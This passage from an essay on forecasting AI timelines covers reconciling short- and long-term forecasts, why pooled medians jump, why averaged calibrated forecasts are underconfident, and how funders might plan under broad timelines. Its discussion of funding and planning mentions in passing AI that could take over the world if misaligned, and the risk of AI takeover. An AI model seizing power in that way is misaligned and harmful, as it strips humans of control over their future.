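(The real and simulated results use different measures of error.)

In the simulation, adding up the monthly forecasts gave very inaccurate results, because the monthly model missed the trend and its errors accumulated over ten years. Reconciliation used the annual forecasts to correct the monthly ones. When the monthly model had the right form and only its coefficients were uncertain, adding up the monthly forecasts worked best, and reconciliation made them up to 1% worse.

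On real data, one version of the method made quarterly forecasts 5.5% worse when used with another standard model. In a case study of 13 series on UK emergency departments, reconciliation cut the annual error by 43% and the one-week error by 17%, but the annual figure is based on only one result per series.

By contrast, Neubauer and Filzmoser (2024) show in *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* that, for a common family of time-series models, the theoretically best reconciliation amounts to adding up the short-term forecasts. Their simulations suggest that this also holds for some misspecified models. If they are right, a separate long-term model fitted to the same data may add little. But a long-term AI forecast can use other information, such as companies' plans for compute, which is a better reason to reconcile it with the short-term forecast than any general result about monthly and annual data.

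### Why pooled medians jump

A fixed-weight average (statisticians call it a *linear pool*) is coherent, but its median can be very unstable. Suppose a fast view gives TED-AI a 90% chance by the end of 2030 and 95% by the end of 2040, while a slow view gives 10% and 30%. A forecaster who slightly lowers her weight on the fast view gets these results, with probability spread evenly between the two dates:

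| Weight on fast view | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2040 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 62.5% | End of 2030 |
| 0.45 | 46% | 59.3% | Early 2034 |
| 0.40 | 42% | 56% | Autumn 2036 |

Lowering the fast view's weight from 0.50 to 0.45 makes the combined forecast's median about three years later, although neither view has changed and the chance by 2030 has fallen by only four percentage points. The fast view puts nearly all its probability before 2030 and the slow view puts most of its probability after 2040, so the combined forecast puts little in the 2030s. Its cumulative probability rises by only about 1.3 points a year in that decade, so the median has to move about three years to make up the four points.

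The median moves much less in the other direction, as it does with Lifland's skewed distribution for AC. If the fast view's 90% and the slow view's 10% are each spread evenly over the four years to the end of 2030, raising the fast view's weight to 0.55 brings the median forward by less than four months. A reader who follows only the median would think the forecaster overreacts to bad news about AI progress and ignores good news.

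### Averages that are too cautious

Even if every forecaster is well calibrated, the average of their probabilities usually isn't. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that a linear pool of different calibrated forecasts is underconfident, meaning its probabilities are too close to the middle.

A small example shows why. An event has a 50% chance of happening. Two forecasters each have a separate clue that points the right way 80% of the time, so each says either 80% or 20% and is perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, the average is 80%. But two independent clues now point to the event, and its actual chance is

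0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%

If both forecasters had the same clue, the answer would still be 80%, because the second forecast would add nothing. So how far to push a combined forecast towards 0% or 100% depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Someone who pools ten AI forecasts and makes the result more extreme assumes that the forecasters' evidence is at least partly independent, which is doubtful when most of them started from the same few measurements.

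Overconfident forecasters are a further reason for caution. Pooling makes their ranges wider, which would have improved the AI Digest's revenue forecasts.

### Combining AI timelines in practice

Metaculus combines the forecasts of everyone who answers a question. Sarma and colleagues report that its median forecast date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The combined forecasts have been well calibrated on resolved questions, but most of those were short-term. A question about AGI also needs a definition that someone can check, and a narrower definition is usually easier to meet, so the forecast dates may be too early for AGI in a broader sense.

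Sarma and colleagues compare surveys, prediction sites and compute-based models rather than combining them into one distribution. They consider the general move towards earlier dates more convincing because it appears across independent methods. The methods are only partly independent, though, since people who answer surveys or forecast on Metaculus can read the compute-based models. The AI Futures Project uses judgement to weigh its several methods for dating AC.

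In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord prefers to keep the whole range of forecasts. He suggests that mixing the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil for AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs would be a reasonable choice. He argues that a narrow forecast requires dismissing too many informed people, and that the experts' own distributions are broad anyway. His median date is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval is three to 100 years away.

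### Planning on a broad distribution

Ord thinks planners should prepare for transformative AI to arrive early or late instead of planning around a single year. A book, for example, takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI roughly a one in five chance of arriving by then, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best project takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI. The calculation is sensitive to the chance of early arrival, so the same book keeps less than half its value for someone whose median arrival date is less than five years away.

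One reply is that people should give short timelines more weight in their actions than in their forecasts. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, and the risk of an AI takeover may be higher, so each person's work could matter more. Suppose a funder gives early arrival a 20% chance and thinks a grant aimed at early arrival would do three times as much good if AI comes early as a grant aimed at late arrival would if AI comes late. The expected value is then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the first grant and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the second. If she divided her money in proportion to these values, she would spend 43% on early arrival, not 20%. Ord accepts the case for hedging, but suspects that people already working on AI safety may be going beyond hedging and betting on early arrival.

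Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. A later date gives people more time to recruit, raise money and learn. The note reports that the effective altruism community, which funds and does much of this work, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold in the eight years from 2027 to 2035.

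MacAskill and Taylor also estimate that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if automation came by 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a few people would be less likely to seize extreme power. Work on takeover risk would therefore have to reduce that risk by 30% to 50% more in the 2027 case to be equally valuable. They think experienced researchers and policymakers can plausibly do that, but funders can do more if AI takes longer. For work on improving the future in other ways, they favour focusing on timelines of more than ten years. These estimates involve a lot of guesswork, but they show that the extra weight on short timelines depends on the kind of work.

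The extra weight on early arrival belongs in the plan rather than the forecast. If the forecaster had raised her published probability from 20% to 43% because early arrival matters more, a funder who then applied her own weight of three would count the same consideration twice and spend 69% of her money on early arrival.

People who share a forecast can still make different plans. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney agrees with Ord about broad timelines but thinks people should specialise. Staff at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all give the same probabilities.
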